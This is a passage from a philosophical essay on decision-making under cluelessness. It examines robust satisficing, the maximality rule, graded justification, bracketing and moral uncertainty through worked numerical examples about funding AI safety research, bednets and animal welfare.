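The foundation could apply the standard to the total value of the future instead of to the change the research makes. In DiGiovanni's model, that total lies between −0.5 and 2, and the research shifts it by less than 0.1 in expectation. The research would therefore rarely change whether the future is good enough.

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) discuss two challenges to robust satisficing. One is that the norm may seem plausible only because people are implicitly relying on probabilities. Suppose the foundation considers three futures for its deception test. In two of them, companies or regulators use the test to stop dangerous releases, and in the third, companies become careless, so the test does well in two futures out of three. If the foundation splits the third future into four, according to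 which company becomes careless, the test does well in only two out of six. To decide which count is right, the foundation would have to know how much weight each future deserves, which is very close to knowing how probable it is.

The other challenge is to explain why anyone should settle for an option that is merely good enough. Two projects might be good enough in exactly the same futures even though one does far better in all of them. A funder who cares about robustness could still look for the best option, for instance by minimising the largest regret. In the opening example, she would choose A, which is at most 9 units behind the best option in any future, compared with 10 for the default and 11 for B.

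*Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* also raises the question of whether methods like this are new criteria for what makes a decision right, or heuristics that help an institution reach decisions that are good by some other criterion. We can leave this question open for a flood wall, because the city will eventually find out whether its wall works. But nobody will be able to check whether the method picked AI projects with good total consequences. DiGiovanni's normative premise requires some reason to think that a heuristic tends to favour the same acts as a full tally of consequences would, and success with flood walls gives us little reason to think so.

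### Options that are never best

Three other proposals come from an essay competition for critics of DiGiovanni's argument. The organisers published selected entries in August 2026 for the Effective Altruism Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). Aldred (2026), in *Results*, reports that the competition drew 76 essays. The judges (Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni) saw some promise in the winning essays but did not significantly change their minds, and they decided not to award a separate prize of up to $50,000.

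This is only weak evidence that the argument withstands criticism. DiGiovanni was judging replies to his own work, he credits Clifton with some of its key points, and Mogensen had written in support of the maximality rule. But they gave smaller prizes to Elliott Thornley and Magnus Vinding, who both argue that DiGiovanni's conclusion doesn't follow.

Thornley, a philosopher, accepts imprecise probabilities for the sake of argument. He starts from an odd result that Mogensen conceded: the maximality rule can permit an option that isn't best under any probability function. The table repeats Mogensen's example and adds a coin toss.

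| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| One bet | 10 | 0 |
| The opposite bet | 0 | 10 |
| Safe option | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a fair coin to choose a bet | 5 | 5 |

Neither bet beats the safe option on both functions, but tossing a coin to choose between the bets does, because on each function the toss is worth the average of the two bets. Someone who follows the maximality rule and can toss a coin should therefore reject the safe option.

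More generally, suppose there are finitely many options to draw on and the representor contains every mixture of its members. Then if an option isn't best on any function, some lottery over the other options beats it on every function. Thornley takes this result from a 1984 paper by Pearce. The result can fail if the representor leaves out mixtures. If the safe option were worth 6, it still wouldn't be best on either function in the table, but no lottery over the bets would beat it on both. It would, however, be best on an even mixture of the two functions, where each bet is worth 5.

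Thornley gives a more vivid version in which someone can save 100 lives if a certain claim is true, save 100 lives if it is false, or save one life for sure. Given their evidence, the claim's probability could be anything from below 1% to above 99%, so they can't say that either gamble has a higher expected value than saving one life. Thornley still thinks it would be wrong to save only one. Tossing a coin to choose between the gambles would save 50 lives in expectation, whatever the claim's probability.

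To refute DiGiovanni's general conclusion, Thornley needs only one real option that is not best on any admissible function. He proposes giving $5 to Make-A-Wish. That would be best on some admissible function only if reflecting on her present evidence could lead the donor to rank $5 above both $4.99 and $5.01, and she knows nothing that singles out $5. Thornley infers that some lottery is better than giving $5, although the donor may never find out which one.

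A commenter on the Forum spotted a gap in this inference. A donor who has no grounds for ranking $5 above its neighbours may have no grounds for ranking it below them either. If the three amounts tie for best on some function, giving $5 can't be ruled out as never best. Such ties arise easily, as in the deception test. Suppose the foundation can pay any share of the million dollars, and the project's expected value is proportional to the share. If the representor contains mixtures, it includes a function on which the project has a 0.375 chance of helping. On that function every share is worth 0, so they all tie for best, and Thornley's argument excludes none of them.

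Thornley also says that a clueless person may choose any option that is uniquely best on at least one of her probability functions, because no other option or lottery can beat it on all of them. To find such an option, she can write down the probabilities she would give if forced to name numbers, and maximise expected value. Thornley remarks that this takes clueless people almost back to where they began. A commenter replied that someone with a single probability function has to use it for every decision, whereas Thornley's clueless person can use one function today and another tomorrow. Thornley agreed that he may have overstated the similarity.

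Thornley's rule makes no difference to the foundation's original choice between funding the test and declining. When there are only two options, an option that is never best loses on every function, so the maximality rule already forbids it. Funding is uniquely best if the chance of success is 0.5, and declining is uniquely best if it is 0.3, so Thornley's rule permits both. In the opening example, his rule forbids the default and permits both A and B.

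Clifton calls the idea neat but thinks that being best on one function is very thin support. For an employee of a relatively responsible AI company, staying might be uniquely best on one function and terrible on another, on which leaving to push for a pause in AI development is best. Thornley's rule permits either choice. Clifton is therefore reluctant to let such support override other moral views. He imagines an option that is excellent by common-sense moral standards but never best in impartial terms. Its two rivals are mediocre by common-sense standards, and each is best on one function and terrible on another. Clifton thinks the first option should at least be permissible. Thornley replies that it can be, once we take other moral views into account, just as we may refuse to push someone in front of a trolley to save five people.

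Clifton also objects to the preference for tossing the coin. Before the toss, the foundation prefers the lottery to the safe option. Once the coin has landed, the foundation is left with one of the bets, which it doesn't prefer to the safe option, so it no longer has an impartial reason to carry out the plan. Thornley doesn't recommend lotteries, because no function ranks a lottery as uniquely best, but he uses the preference for the lottery to rule out the safe option. People who accept Negative Dominance, which caused trouble in the case of the artist and the banker, will share Clifton's discomfort. Clifton admits he has no better rule.

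### Better to a degree

Vinding objects to how abruptly the maximality rule's verdicts can change. In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, he imagines a group of beings who face torture for life. The expected effect of acting ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it, and the maximality rule permits doing nothing. If slight new evidence raised the bottom of the range to preventing a nanosecond of torture, the rule would forbid doing nothing. Vinding finds it implausible that such a tiny change should matter so much when the strong case for acting made no difference before.

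He proposes that one option can be better than another to some degree. He offers a formula as an illustration and doesn't claim it is the best one. Across the representor, each option has a range of expected values. Let M be the midpoint of that range and h half its width. If one option beats the other on every function, Vinding favours it fully, which we can write as a score of 1. Otherwise, the score of A against B is

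(M(A) − M(B)) ÷ (h(A) + h(B)).

A positive score favours A and a negative score favours B. In the opening example, A is worth 1 on both functions, so its range has no width, while B's range runs from −10 to 10. The score is (1 − 0) ÷ (0 + 10) = 0.1, which slightly favours A. If B were worth −5 on the second function instead of −10, its midpoint would be 2.5 and its half-width 7.5, and the score would be (1 − 2.5) ÷ 7.5 = −0.2. The formula would then favour B, even though only A passes the robustness screen.

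When the alternative is inaction, with a value of 0, the score of a project whose range crosses zero is the share of the range above zero minus the share below it. The deception test was worth +20 or −12, so 20/32 of its range is above zero, 12/32 is below, and its score is 0.25. Vinding would say that the foundation has some impartial reason to fund it. His formula also gives weight to near-term benefits. If a project certainly saves 10 lives, and its long-run effects are worth anything between −1,000 and +1,000 lives, its range runs from −990 to +1,010 and its score is 0.01.

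The formula only partly answers the complaint that a single outlying function has too much influence. If a thousand functions assign a project a value of +20 and one assigns it −0.1, the score is about 0.99, which seems right. But if that one function assigns −30 instead, the midpoint falls to −5 and the score to −0.2. Because the formula uses only the highest and lowest values, one function out of 1,001 can turn a positive score negative.

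Vinding suggests that a better version could take into account which functions the evidence supports more strongly. A commenter doubts that a representor contains this information, because a function that was clearly less plausible than another wouldn't be in the representor at all. The commenter argues that several functions remain only because our reasons don't settle how they compare, so we have no basis for calling one of them an outlier. Vinding replies that if we can tell plausible functions from implausible ones, it would be surprising if we could never make finer distinctions.

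Clifton raises a more technical problem, about consequences that two options share. Vinding illustrates it with four probability functions.

| | Expected value on each function | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 to 1 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −2 to 0 |
| Shared background | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −1 to 1 |
| A with the background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −2 to 0 |
| B with the background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 to 1 |

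A scores 0.5 against B without the background and −0.5 with it, even though the background is the same whichever option we choose. A funder's ranking of two AI projects could therefore depend on how well life is going in a galaxy that neither project can affect. Vinding says this isn't obviously a defect, because he is comparing expectations about total outcomes, which include the background. He also notes that such reversals happen only where the maximality rule gives no ranking. Still, it is hard to see why something neither project can change should be a reason to prefer one of them.

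If Clifton developed a graded rule, he would use the midpoint of the difference between two options, so that anything they share cancels out. He notes that this can make preferences cyclic. Suppose that, on three functions, A is worth 1, 1 and −2, B is worth −1, 2 and −1, and inaction is always worth 0. Then A minus B is 2, −1 and −1, B minus inaction is −1, 2 and −1, and inaction minus A is −1, −1 and 2. Each difference ranges from −1 to 2 and has a midpoint of 0.5, so A beats B, B beats inaction, and inaction beats A. Someone with these preferences would be easy to exploit with a money pump.

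### How much depends on the edges

Clifton mainly worries that, in practice, the boundaries of a representor are too fuzzy for us to say whether one option is better than another even to some degree. DiGiovanni's model of AI safety research is a useful test because it has explicit ranges. The table gives the research's score against inaction for three versions of the range.

| Source of the range | Lowest net effect | Highest net effect | Score |
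|---|---|---|---|
| The six worked cases | −0.0122 | +0.0058 | −0.36 |
| The full ranges | −0.0845 | +0.0920 | +0.04 |
| The full ranges, with the probability of malevolent humans fixed | −0.0350 | +0.0365 | +0.02 |

DiGiovanni chose the six cases to illustrate how the research could succeed or fail, not to serve as a complete representor. But people often think about a project by working through a few plausible scenarios. Doing that here would give a moderate case against the research, while using the full ranges would give a very slight case for it.

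Even the slight case for the research depends on the exact value of one input. DiGiovanni lets the research raise the probability of "other" futures by at most 0.026. If we lower that limit to 0.022 and leave everything else alone, the highest net effect falls to 0.084 and the score to about −0.003, so the formula now counts against the research. Because the inputs are invented, nobody could defend choosing 0.026 over 0.022.

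For this project, Clifton's objection succeeds. Vinding could accept that, because he says that scores near zero may be too vague to favour either side. He argues that far fewer cases are unclear on his approach than under the maximality rule. In the torture case, the score is almost 1, and no reasonable change to the edges would make it negative. The deception test falls between these two cases. If the lowest admissible chance of success were 0.25 instead of 0.3, the test would be worth −20 on the most pessimistic function, and its score would fall from 0.25 to 0.

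So the graded approach can handle vague boundaries if some strategies have high scores. Vinding's best candidates are doing research that improves our estimates and building up money and talent that altruists can use later. He thinks unawareness counts in their favour, because part of their value is that they would let people act on considerations nobody has discovered yet. He also suggests comparing the strategy that looks best with the one that looks worst, since the difference between them should be easier to see than the difference between either and inaction.

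DiGiovanni doubts this will help. When he tries to account for everything he might be missing, he sees no reason to think the top of a strategy's range is further from zero than the bottom. Building up resources could also affect lock-in events in ways that outweigh its intended benefits. Vinding replies that large and uncertain side effects weaken the case for a strategy but don't defeat it. But under his own formula, symmetrical side effects push a score towards zero, where vague edges matter most. He therefore needs an argument that the side effects are small or tend to be good, and he admits that his point about unawareness needs more work.

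### Acting as if one were not clueless

Some people would ignore cluelessness on practical grounds. They reason that if nobody can compare the total consequences of two acts, it does no harm to act as if we could, and if we can compare them, we will be glad we tried. This argument is a wager, since it recommends acting on a possibility because of what would follow if it were true.

Toby Crisford defends a careful version in his competition essay. He imagines a gambler with no memories who has seen 99 of the 100 balls in a box, all red, and must bet on the colour of the last one. If she starts out giving more weight to simple patterns, she will be over 99% confident that it is red. If she starts out treating every possible colouring as equally likely, the chance of red is still 50%, and she could never learn anything from looking at more balls. Crisford thinks she may act on the first starting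 point, even if she sees no other reason to favour it, because it is the only one that lets evidence improve her decisions.

The gambler has nothing to lose, because red and blue are equally good bets from the other starting point. A clueless funder isn't in that position, because on DiGiovanni's view an indeterminate value is not the same as zero. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 1% chance that she isn't clueless, in which case a project is worth +100. If the project were worth 0 whenever she was clueless, it would be worth 0.01 × 100 = +1 overall, and she should fund it. But if its value when she is clueless ranges from −1,000 to +1,000, its overall value ranges from 1 − 990 = −989 to 1 + 990 = +991.

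Under the maximality rule, the extra unit makes no difference. With these figures, the wager succeeds only if the funder is more than about 91% confident that she isn't clueless. Vinding's formula scores the project at 1 ÷ 990, or about 0.001, so on his view the wager provides a reason, but a very small one. A funder who wants to rely on a small chance of not being clueless therefore has to reject the maximality rule first.

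In his full proposal, Crisford suggests adopting prior beliefs under which good decisions are possible, rather than relying on a small chance. Under his preferred prior, the total effects of two randomly chosen acts usually differ by no more than the range of value that one person might experience. Strong evidence can overturn this assumption, but weak evidence hardly affects it.

Suppose, for example, that the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one life, and that the errors in our estimates also follow a bell curve. We should then multiply an estimate that has a standard error of s lives by 1 ÷ (1 + s²). If we estimate from good evidence that a donation for bednets saves one life, with a standard error of 0.5, we should expect it to save 0.8 lives. If we estimate from a speculative argument that a donation for AI safety saves a million lives, with a standard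 error of a million, we should expect it to save about a millionth of a life.

With this prior, the donor gives to bednets unless someone finds much better evidence about AI. Another donor might also act as if she weren't clueless, but keep a prior that allows for enormous effects and support AI safety. Crisford prefers his own prior because estimates based on it don't swing wildly with every new argument. He compares this to statisticians avoiding models that fit the noise in their data. But statisticians can test a model on held-back data, and he concedes that nobody can do this for the far future. His prior would make decisions more stable, but that stability isn't evidence that they would have better consequences.

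Vinding suggests a wager on decision rules instead. Someone who can't decide between the maximality rule and a graded rule can follow the graded rule without breaking the maximality rule, at least when choosing between two options. The graded rule never favours an option that loses on every function, and the maximality rule forbids only those options. This avoids the problem of indeterminate values, because she doesn't need to claim that the project is worth nothing if she is clueless. She may still have other reasons to consider. For example, if the foundation has promised its money to another cause, a score of 0.04 for AI safety research is a weak reason to break the promise.

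## Setting aside the consequences that cannot be compared

Many people would ignore the far future when they can't tell which option is better for it. A donor choosing between bednets and Make-A-Wish could compare saving one child's life with granting another's wish, and leave out the effects on population and extinction. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into exact rules.

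They accept that the donor can't compare the total consequences of the two gifts, and offer a different account of what an impartial person should do then. On their account, called *bracketing*, the person chooses on the basis of the beneficiaries they can compare. Bracketing isn't a way to estimate the total, and it doesn't discount effects for being late or improbable. Someone using it could set aside even an effect expected next week, if nobody could tell whether that effect was good or bad.

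### Two ways to leave people out

The donor compares two options for a group of beneficiaries by adding up the group's expected welfare under each. The comparison is indeterminate if the first option has the higher total under one function in her representor and the second has the higher total under another. Otherwise it is determinate.

*Bottom-up bracketing* considers each beneficiary separately and drops those for whom the comparison between two options is indeterminate. It then compares the total welfare of the rest under each option. *Top-down bracketing* uses every group that has a determinate comparison and isn't part of a larger group that also has one. It ranks one option above another if the first is at least as good for all of these groups and better for at least one.

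The paper illustrates both rules with the choice between the charities, treating the future as a single beneficiary that does badly if resources run out.

| | Child at risk of malaria | Child who wants a wish | Future, if resources run out | Future, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Make-A-Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

Suppose the chance of resources running out is 0.3 if the donor pays for the wish, and anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 if she pays for bednets. Make-A-Wish is then worth 5 for the future, and bednets are worth anywhere from −70 to 20. The bottom-up rule sets the future aside, so bednets come out ahead by 10 to 1. The top-down rule gives the same result, because the two children are the single largest group for which the comparison is determinate.

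The paper actually starts the range at 0.3, which makes the example fail. Bednets are then worth at most 5 for the future, so they are never better for it than Make-A-Wish and usually worse. Because the charities' effects on the future can now be compared, those effects are not set aside, and neither rule can rank the charities. Kollin and his co-authors could easily repair the example, but its failure exposes a weakness in bracketing, which, like Vinding's formula, can depend on exactly where a range ends. If the lower end moves from 0.30 to 0.29, bracketing goes from giving no ranking to favouring bednets.

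The two rules disagree in a case with three people and one event. The donor knows nothing about how likely the event is, so her representor contains every probability from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the welfare if the event happens, then the welfare if it doesn't.

| Option | First person | Second person | Third person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 11, 11 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0, 20 | 20, 0 | 20, 20 |

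A is better for the second person if the event's probability is above two-thirds, and better for the third if it is below one-third. Both comparisons are indeterminate, so the bottom-up rule leaves out both people and chooses A because it gives the first person one more unit. The top-down rule chooses B because the three people together get 20 under B and 11 under A, whichever probability function is used.

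The bottom-up rule therefore violates *statewise dominance*, the principle that an option is better if its total is better however things turn out. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down rule for this reason. They also reject a compromise that follows the total when it is determinate and drops individuals only when it isn't. If we add a fourth person whose prospects are unclear enough to make the total indeterminate, under the compromise we would go back to choosing A, even though the second and third people together would gain 10 units from B.

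The top-down rule also has an odd feature. Suppose there are two people like the first person, each of whom gets 1 unit from A. One charity looks after one of them and the second person, and another charity looks after the other and the third person. Each charity chooses A when it applies the rule to its own clients, but the rule favors B, by 20 to 12, when applied to all four people. The authors accept this because the second and third people provide a clear reason for B only when considered together.

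### Rankings that go in a circle

Both rules can rank three options in a cycle. In the next case, the donor again knows nothing about the event.

| Option | First person | Second person, if the event happens | Second person, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 20 |

It is indeterminate whether X or Y is better for the second person, and likewise for Y and Z. Both comparisons therefore depend only on the first person's outcomes, so X beats Y and Y beats Z. But Z is better than X for the second person by at least 8 units, which outweighs the first person's loss of 2, so Z beats X.

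Kollin and colleagues answer that "X beats Y" need only mean that someone choosing between just those two should choose X. They don't have to claim that X is better than Y, which would commit them to a cycle of three options, each better than the next. When all three are available, they would permit choosing any of them.

A cycle also exposes the donor to a money pump, which the paper calls a *value pump*. Suppose she has X and can first swap it for X−, which is slightly worse for everyone. If she declines, she can swap X for Y, and if she declines that too, she can swap X for Z. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would take Z at the last step, so the middle step is a choice between Y and Z, and she would take Y. The first step is therefore a choice between X− and Y, and bracketing ranks X− higher, so she gives up X for a worse version of it.

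Their solution, which adapts an idea of Wlodek Rabinowicz's, is to compare the totals before bracketing. The donor first rules out any plan if another workable plan leads to an option with a higher total on every function. Z has a higher total than both X and X− on every function, so she rules out plans that end in either. Only Y and Z remain, and she chooses Y by bracketing. She escapes the pump, but at the first step she has to pass over X− for Y, even though she would choose X− if those were the only two options.

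The authors aren't confident that this is the best way to extend bracketing to a series of choices. Their rule doesn't always require a donor to learn something that would make the comparison determinate for more people, even when she could. This is a serious gap for anyone deciding whether to fund research on AI, since much of that research is meant to inform later decisions.

The philosopher Brian Hedden raises a more basic objection. When two options are incomparable for someone, the reasons on each side aren't equally strong, so there is no tie for another person's interests to break. Kollin and colleagues reply that this objection assumes a model of weighing reasons that they reject. They may be right, but their argument for bracketing is mainly that it gives sensible answers in cases like the bednets, so someone who doesn't find those answers sensible has little reason to adopt it.

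### Asking each person first

An entry in the 2026 essay competition defends the bottom-up rule by denying that totals should come first. If we asked each person in the three-person case which option she wants for her own sake, given the donor's beliefs, the first would choose A. The other two would have no complaint about either option, because neither is clearly better for them. Since nobody would ask for B, an altruist who cares about individuals should choose A.

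The essay supports this with Shelly Kagan's case of an infinite line of people, with exactly one person at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. If everyone gained 100 units, they would all be much better off, but there would still be exactly one person at each level, so a description that leaves out who is at which level would show no change. The case shows that it can matter who gets what, but not that we must settle each person's comparison before adding any of them up.

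The appeal to complaints also depends on what the people can arrange among themselves. Suppose the benefits are money, and the second and third people agree beforehand to split whatever they get equally. Whether or not the event happens, they would each receive 5 from A and 10 from B, so both would ask for B. It seems strange that their agreement should change what the donor ought to do when the sums she can give are the same.

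A commenter on the essay thinks the bottom-up rule is far from consequentialism, because it can choose an option that the donor knows has the lower total. The essay's author says this depends on how narrowly one defines consequentialism. The commenter's point is decisive for anyone who accepts DiGiovanni's normative premise, because an idealised version of the donor would rank B first whatever probability she gave the event.

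### Who counts as a beneficiary

The two charities also lead to different people being born. Suppose Alice will have a happy life only if the donor pays for bednets, and Carl only if she pays for the wish. If never existing counts as a welfare of zero, bednets are clearly better for Alice and Make-A-Wish is clearly better for Carl. The donor therefore can't set aside the effects on either of them, or on the billions of people like them. She can't compare the two populations, so she still can't tell which charity is better. Clifton and DiGiovanni raised this problem as judges of the competition.

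We could say instead that nobody can compare a life with never existing, and so set aside both Alice and Carl. But then we would also set aside someone who would suffer terribly if the donor chose bednets and would otherwise never exist, and her suffering is surely a reason against creating her. The essay accepts this, and also that bracketing may then give no ranking. On this view, an altruist shouldn't expect a verdict when large groups have clear and opposing interests.

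Kollin and colleagues suggest bracketing over regions of space and time instead of people. A region of the far future might contain Alice or Carl, and the donor can't tell which gift would give it the happier occupant, so bracketing sets that region aside and ranks bednets higher. Clifton thinks using regions gives bracketing a much better chance of ranking real options, but he regrets this because regions don't seem to matter morally. A defender of bracketing may have to choose between units that matter morally and units that produce a ranking.

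People may also be too large a unit for bracketing. One commenter imagines an act that gives someone a snack, leaves broken glass that will very probably injure a stranger in a hundred years, and changes the chance of a lasting dictatorship in an unknown direction. The dictatorship could affect the stranger's whole life, so we can't tell whether the act is better or worse for her overall, and bracketing sets her aside. The person who gets the snack will be dead by then, so the benefit to them still counts. Bracketing by person therefore recommends the act, even though the injury is one of the effects we understand.

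If we divide lives into moments, the moment of injury counts and outweighs the snack. But DiGiovanni points out that moments are even more fragile than people. Countless moments of happiness or suffering in the far future will occur only if the donor chooses one option rather than the other, which brings back the problem of Alice and Carl.

He had already doubted that any way of dividing up effects is privileged. A donor can say she knows that bednets save lives and is clueless about the rest, but she could also say she knows that they make some enormous happy future less likely, through one particular risk, and is clueless about the rest. The person-centred essay answers that it divides effects by person, and that this division is fixed before anyone looks at the verdict, so the donor cannot choose one to suit her conclusion. But the broken glass example shows that two divisions fixed in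 advance can still give opposite verdicts, so she also needs a reason to divide effects by person rather than by moment.

### Leaving out the happiness of possible people

Another entry in the competition tries to keep a long-term focus by dividing consequences into two kinds. *Claims* depend on how well someone's life goes if she exists, while *impersonal value* is the good of creating additional happy lives. Under the principle of *cross-category irrelevance*, no amount of impersonal value weighs against a claim. This approach builds on the procreation asymmetry, the older idea that we have strong reason to make people's lives go well but no comparable reason to create people because they would be happy.

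Suppose a government can cut carbon emissions, or let them rise and spend the savings on creating a vast number of happy artificial minds. Anyone who adds up all welfare has to estimate how much welfare those minds would have. The essay doesn't need that estimate, because it holds that nobody is owed existence, whereas whoever lives in the hotter world is owed protection from grave harm. The resulting duty is to avoid causing foreseeable catastrophes, however far in the future the victims live. The essay accepts that a painless extinction to which everyone freely agreed would wrong nobody.

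The principle leaves out uncertain happiness but keeps uncertain suffering, and that suffering may be enough to leave us clueless. The principle may even count against survival. If an AI project prevents extinction, some of the people who live afterwards will suffer badly, and their claims count against the project while everyone else's happiness doesn't count for it.

The author could reply that we have a duty only where we understand how the harm comes about, as we do with emissions and warming. But that restriction would remove most of the uncertainty about the far future even without the principle. The essay also concedes that an AI project must be shown to lower the risk of catastrophe, and showing this was the original difficulty.

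### When one moral view gives no verdict

Bracketing can also apply to moral views. Suppose a person gives equal weight to impartial consequentialism and ordinary duties, and scores each act by averaging the two. If the value of kicking a puppy is anywhere between −1,000 and +1,000 under impartial consequentialism, and −10 under ordinary duties, the average runs from −505 to +495. She can't even conclude that she shouldn't kick the puppy, because one indeterminate view makes the whole average indeterminate.

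In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025), DiGiovanni applies the top-down rule to moral views instead of beneficiaries. The rule sets aside impartial consequentialism when it gives no verdict, so honesty, promises or care for particular people can decide. Ordinary duties then forbid kicking the puppy, and the foundation that promised its donors to support AI research should keep its promise if no other view counts against doing so. The remaining views are still weighed by how much is at stake on each, so a grave wrong on one can outweigh a trivial benefit on another.

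This version also depends on how one divides up the moral views. Kuutti Lappalainen proposed an example to DiGiovanni in which an engineer finds a dangerous flaw in a product. She can leak it to the press, which has better consequences, or report it internally, which is more loyal. She gives a weight of 0.6 to a mildly partial consequentialism, which scores leaking 45 to 200 points above reporting, and 0.4 to virtue ethics, which scores leaking 70 points below reporting. The weighted total for leaking over reporting runs from −1 to 92, so it doesn't determine which is better. The two views also give different answers when taken separately, so she may do either. But she could also split each view into two.

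| View | Weight | Score for leaking, relative to reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Purely impartial consequentialism | 0.3 | 100 to 300 |
| Purely partial consequentialism | 0.3 | −10 to 100 |
| Virtue ethics that puts honesty first | 0.2 | −40 |
| Virtue ethics that puts loyalty first | 0.2 | −100 |

The total still runs from −1 to 92, but there are now three largest groups of views with a determinate total. Each leaves out just one view, which is never impartial consequentialism, and all three favour leaking. Without the partial view, for instance, the total runs from +2 to +62. So the engineer must leak, even though she has only described the same convictions in more detail. DiGiovanni leaves this problem for later work. He argues that it doesn't affect obviously wrong acts such as kicking the puppy, because however we divide up the views, those that forbid such acts have more weight than those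 that recommend them.

### AI work for people and animals alive now

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours near-term causes, because we generally know more about how to help people soon than in the far future. They don't think lock-in changes this, since efforts to bring about a better lasting state may backfire. They cite Simon Friederich's examples that nuclear disarmament could weaken deterrence and that research on new pathogens could help someone build a weapon.

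However, AI safety work can be important even if we ignore future generations. If AI might kill everyone within a few decades, the people at risk include the children who sleep under bednets. At $4,500 per life, $1 million of bednets saves about 222 people. With eight billion people alive, an AI project of the same cost would save as many people in expectation if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by about one in 36 million.

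But the project still has to lower the risk, and DiGiovanni doubts that we know of one that does. If a dangerous release would kill people alive today, the foundation's deception test may be better for them on one probability function and worse on another. Bracketing would then set them aside along with their descendants, and the foundation would have no reason to fund the test. Bednets avoid this problem because they will have done the children some good, though less, even if an AI disaster kills them later. Bracketing could also favor an AI project with a well-understood benefit to people now, such as protecting them from fraud.

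DiGiovanni also thinks, though less confidently, that even a project that did lower the risk would be unlikely to do more good than the best animal welfare work. He gives no figures, and the comparison depends on how much an animal's suffering counts against a human death. Bracketing is also difficult to apply to animal welfare work. Chickens raised for meat usually live only a few weeks, so a reform that takes years helps none of the birds alive when the campaign begins. If the units are individual birds, the same question arises for the birds it would help as for Alice and Carl.

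Clifton describes another difficulty. A campaign to reduce meat consumption spares farmed animals but may increase the number of wild animals, whose lives may be bad. The campaign could then be better than doing nothing on one of the largest determinate groups, built up from farmed animals, but worse on another, built up from wild animals. In that case the top-down rule wouldn't rank the campaign above doing nothing.

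Bracketing across moral views might even lead a donor back to long-term AI work. Suppose she gives 5% weight to an orthodox Bayesian view on which AI safety research has an exact and enormous expected value. Because that view gives a definite verdict, she has no automatic reason to drop it, and its stakes could outweigh everything else. DiGiovanni admits that this conclusion isn't obviously unreasonable. He rejects it because he thinks an expected value based on unjustified probabilities provides a weaker reason than the same figure based on good evidence, so the two shouldn't be compared on the same scale. But a donor who distrusts those probabilities has presumably already given the view a low weight for that reason. DiGiovanni needs to explain why the same defect should also reduce the view's stakes.

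DiGiovanni thinks the answer may vary with the decision. Someone who spends a whole career on long-term AI work gives up a lot of near-term good. But if a friend on an AI company's safety team urgently needs advice, giving it takes little away from near-term causes. In that case, he thinks one should give the advice that the long-term views recommend.

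## How disagreement about value shrinks the set of robust options

Bracketing lets a donor set aside a moral view that gives no verdict. The robustness screen doesn't allow this, and it pairs every serious moral view with every admissible probability function. An intervention that would pass if people only disagreed about what is good, or were only uncertain about what will happen, can therefore fail when both are true.

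### One negative cell in six

Suppose an AI intervention lowers the probability of human extinction by one percentage point, and extinction has a value of zero. On one forecast, the surviving future contains 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. On another, it contains 100 and 60. We can score the intervention on three moral views. A total view subtracts suffering from happiness. A suffering-focused view does the same but counts each unit of suffering three times. A third view counts only people alive now, who gain a little from not dying early, so it scores the intervention at +0.01 on either forecast.

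| Moral view | First forecast | Second forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.01 × (100 − 20) = +0.8 | 0.01 × (100 − 60) = +0.4 |
| Suffering-focused | 0.01 × (100 − 60) = +0.4 | 0.01 × (100 − 180) = −0.8 |
| Only people alive now | +0.01 | +0.01 |

The intervention fails the screen because of one cell, the suffering-focused view under the second forecast. It would pass if everyone accepted the first forecast or if everyone rejected the suffering-focused view. A funder who holds the total view and thinks the first forecast likelier could easily miss the problem. If she checked the second forecast using only her own moral view, and the other moral views using only her own forecast, she would find only positive numbers.

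A view about value need not be extreme to make the intervention fail. On the second forecast, the intervention scores zero when suffering counts about 1.67 times as much as happiness. At a weight of 1.7 on suffering, it scores −0.02 and fails.

Adding a view to M or a probability function to P can remove options from the list of those that pass, but can never add one. An option has to pass on every pairing of a view in M with a function in P, and enlarging either set keeps all the existing pairings. Any option that passes on the larger sets therefore also passes on the smaller ones.

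The number of comparisons also grows quickly. *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) models people who can't rank every pair of options. In its model, r utility functions and s probability functions give r × s comparisons. Five moral views and ten probability functions give 50, and a sixth view adds ten more.

The funder has to keep the pairing that produced −0.8 as long as there is a real chance that future people will fail to discover the correct moral view or to act on it. If they will do both, a funder who supposes that suffering matters three times as much should also expect them to get rid of most of it, and the pairing would drop out. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives reasons to doubt that they will do both. A dictator might learn what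 is right and not care, or might avoid learning it so that his preferences stay as they are.

### What an average needs

The six cells average about +0.14, so a funder who weighted them equally would carry out the intervention. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends a rule of this kind as the default, in which a person weights each moral view by how probable she finds it and picks the option with the highest expected *choiceworthiness*, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing it.

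Averaging assumes that every view can be scored numerically and in the same units. On most numerical views, only the relative sizes of the differences between options matter, so multiplying all of a view's scores by the same positive number doesn't change the view. If we multiply the suffering-focused scores by four, they become +1.6 and −3.2, and the average of the six cells falls to about −0.06. The sign of the average therefore depends on how we scale the views relative to each other. The screen doesn't depend on that choice, because multiplying by a positive number never turns a gain into a loss.

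The original table took a unit of happiness to be worth the same on the total and suffering-focused views. We could instead treat a unit of suffering as equally bad on both, and count happiness for only a third as much on the suffering-focused view. The suffering-focused scores are then +0.13 and −0.27, and the average rises to 0.18. Forethought lists five ways to set the exchange rate between views and notes that philosophers haven't agreed on one, or even on whether such comparisons are meaningful. One of them makes the gap between the best possible outcome and zero the same size on every view. Suppose survival is the best outcome for people alive now, and we raise its value from 1 to 100 to match the best outcome on the total view. Their score goes from +0.01 to +1, and the average more than triples, to about 0.47.

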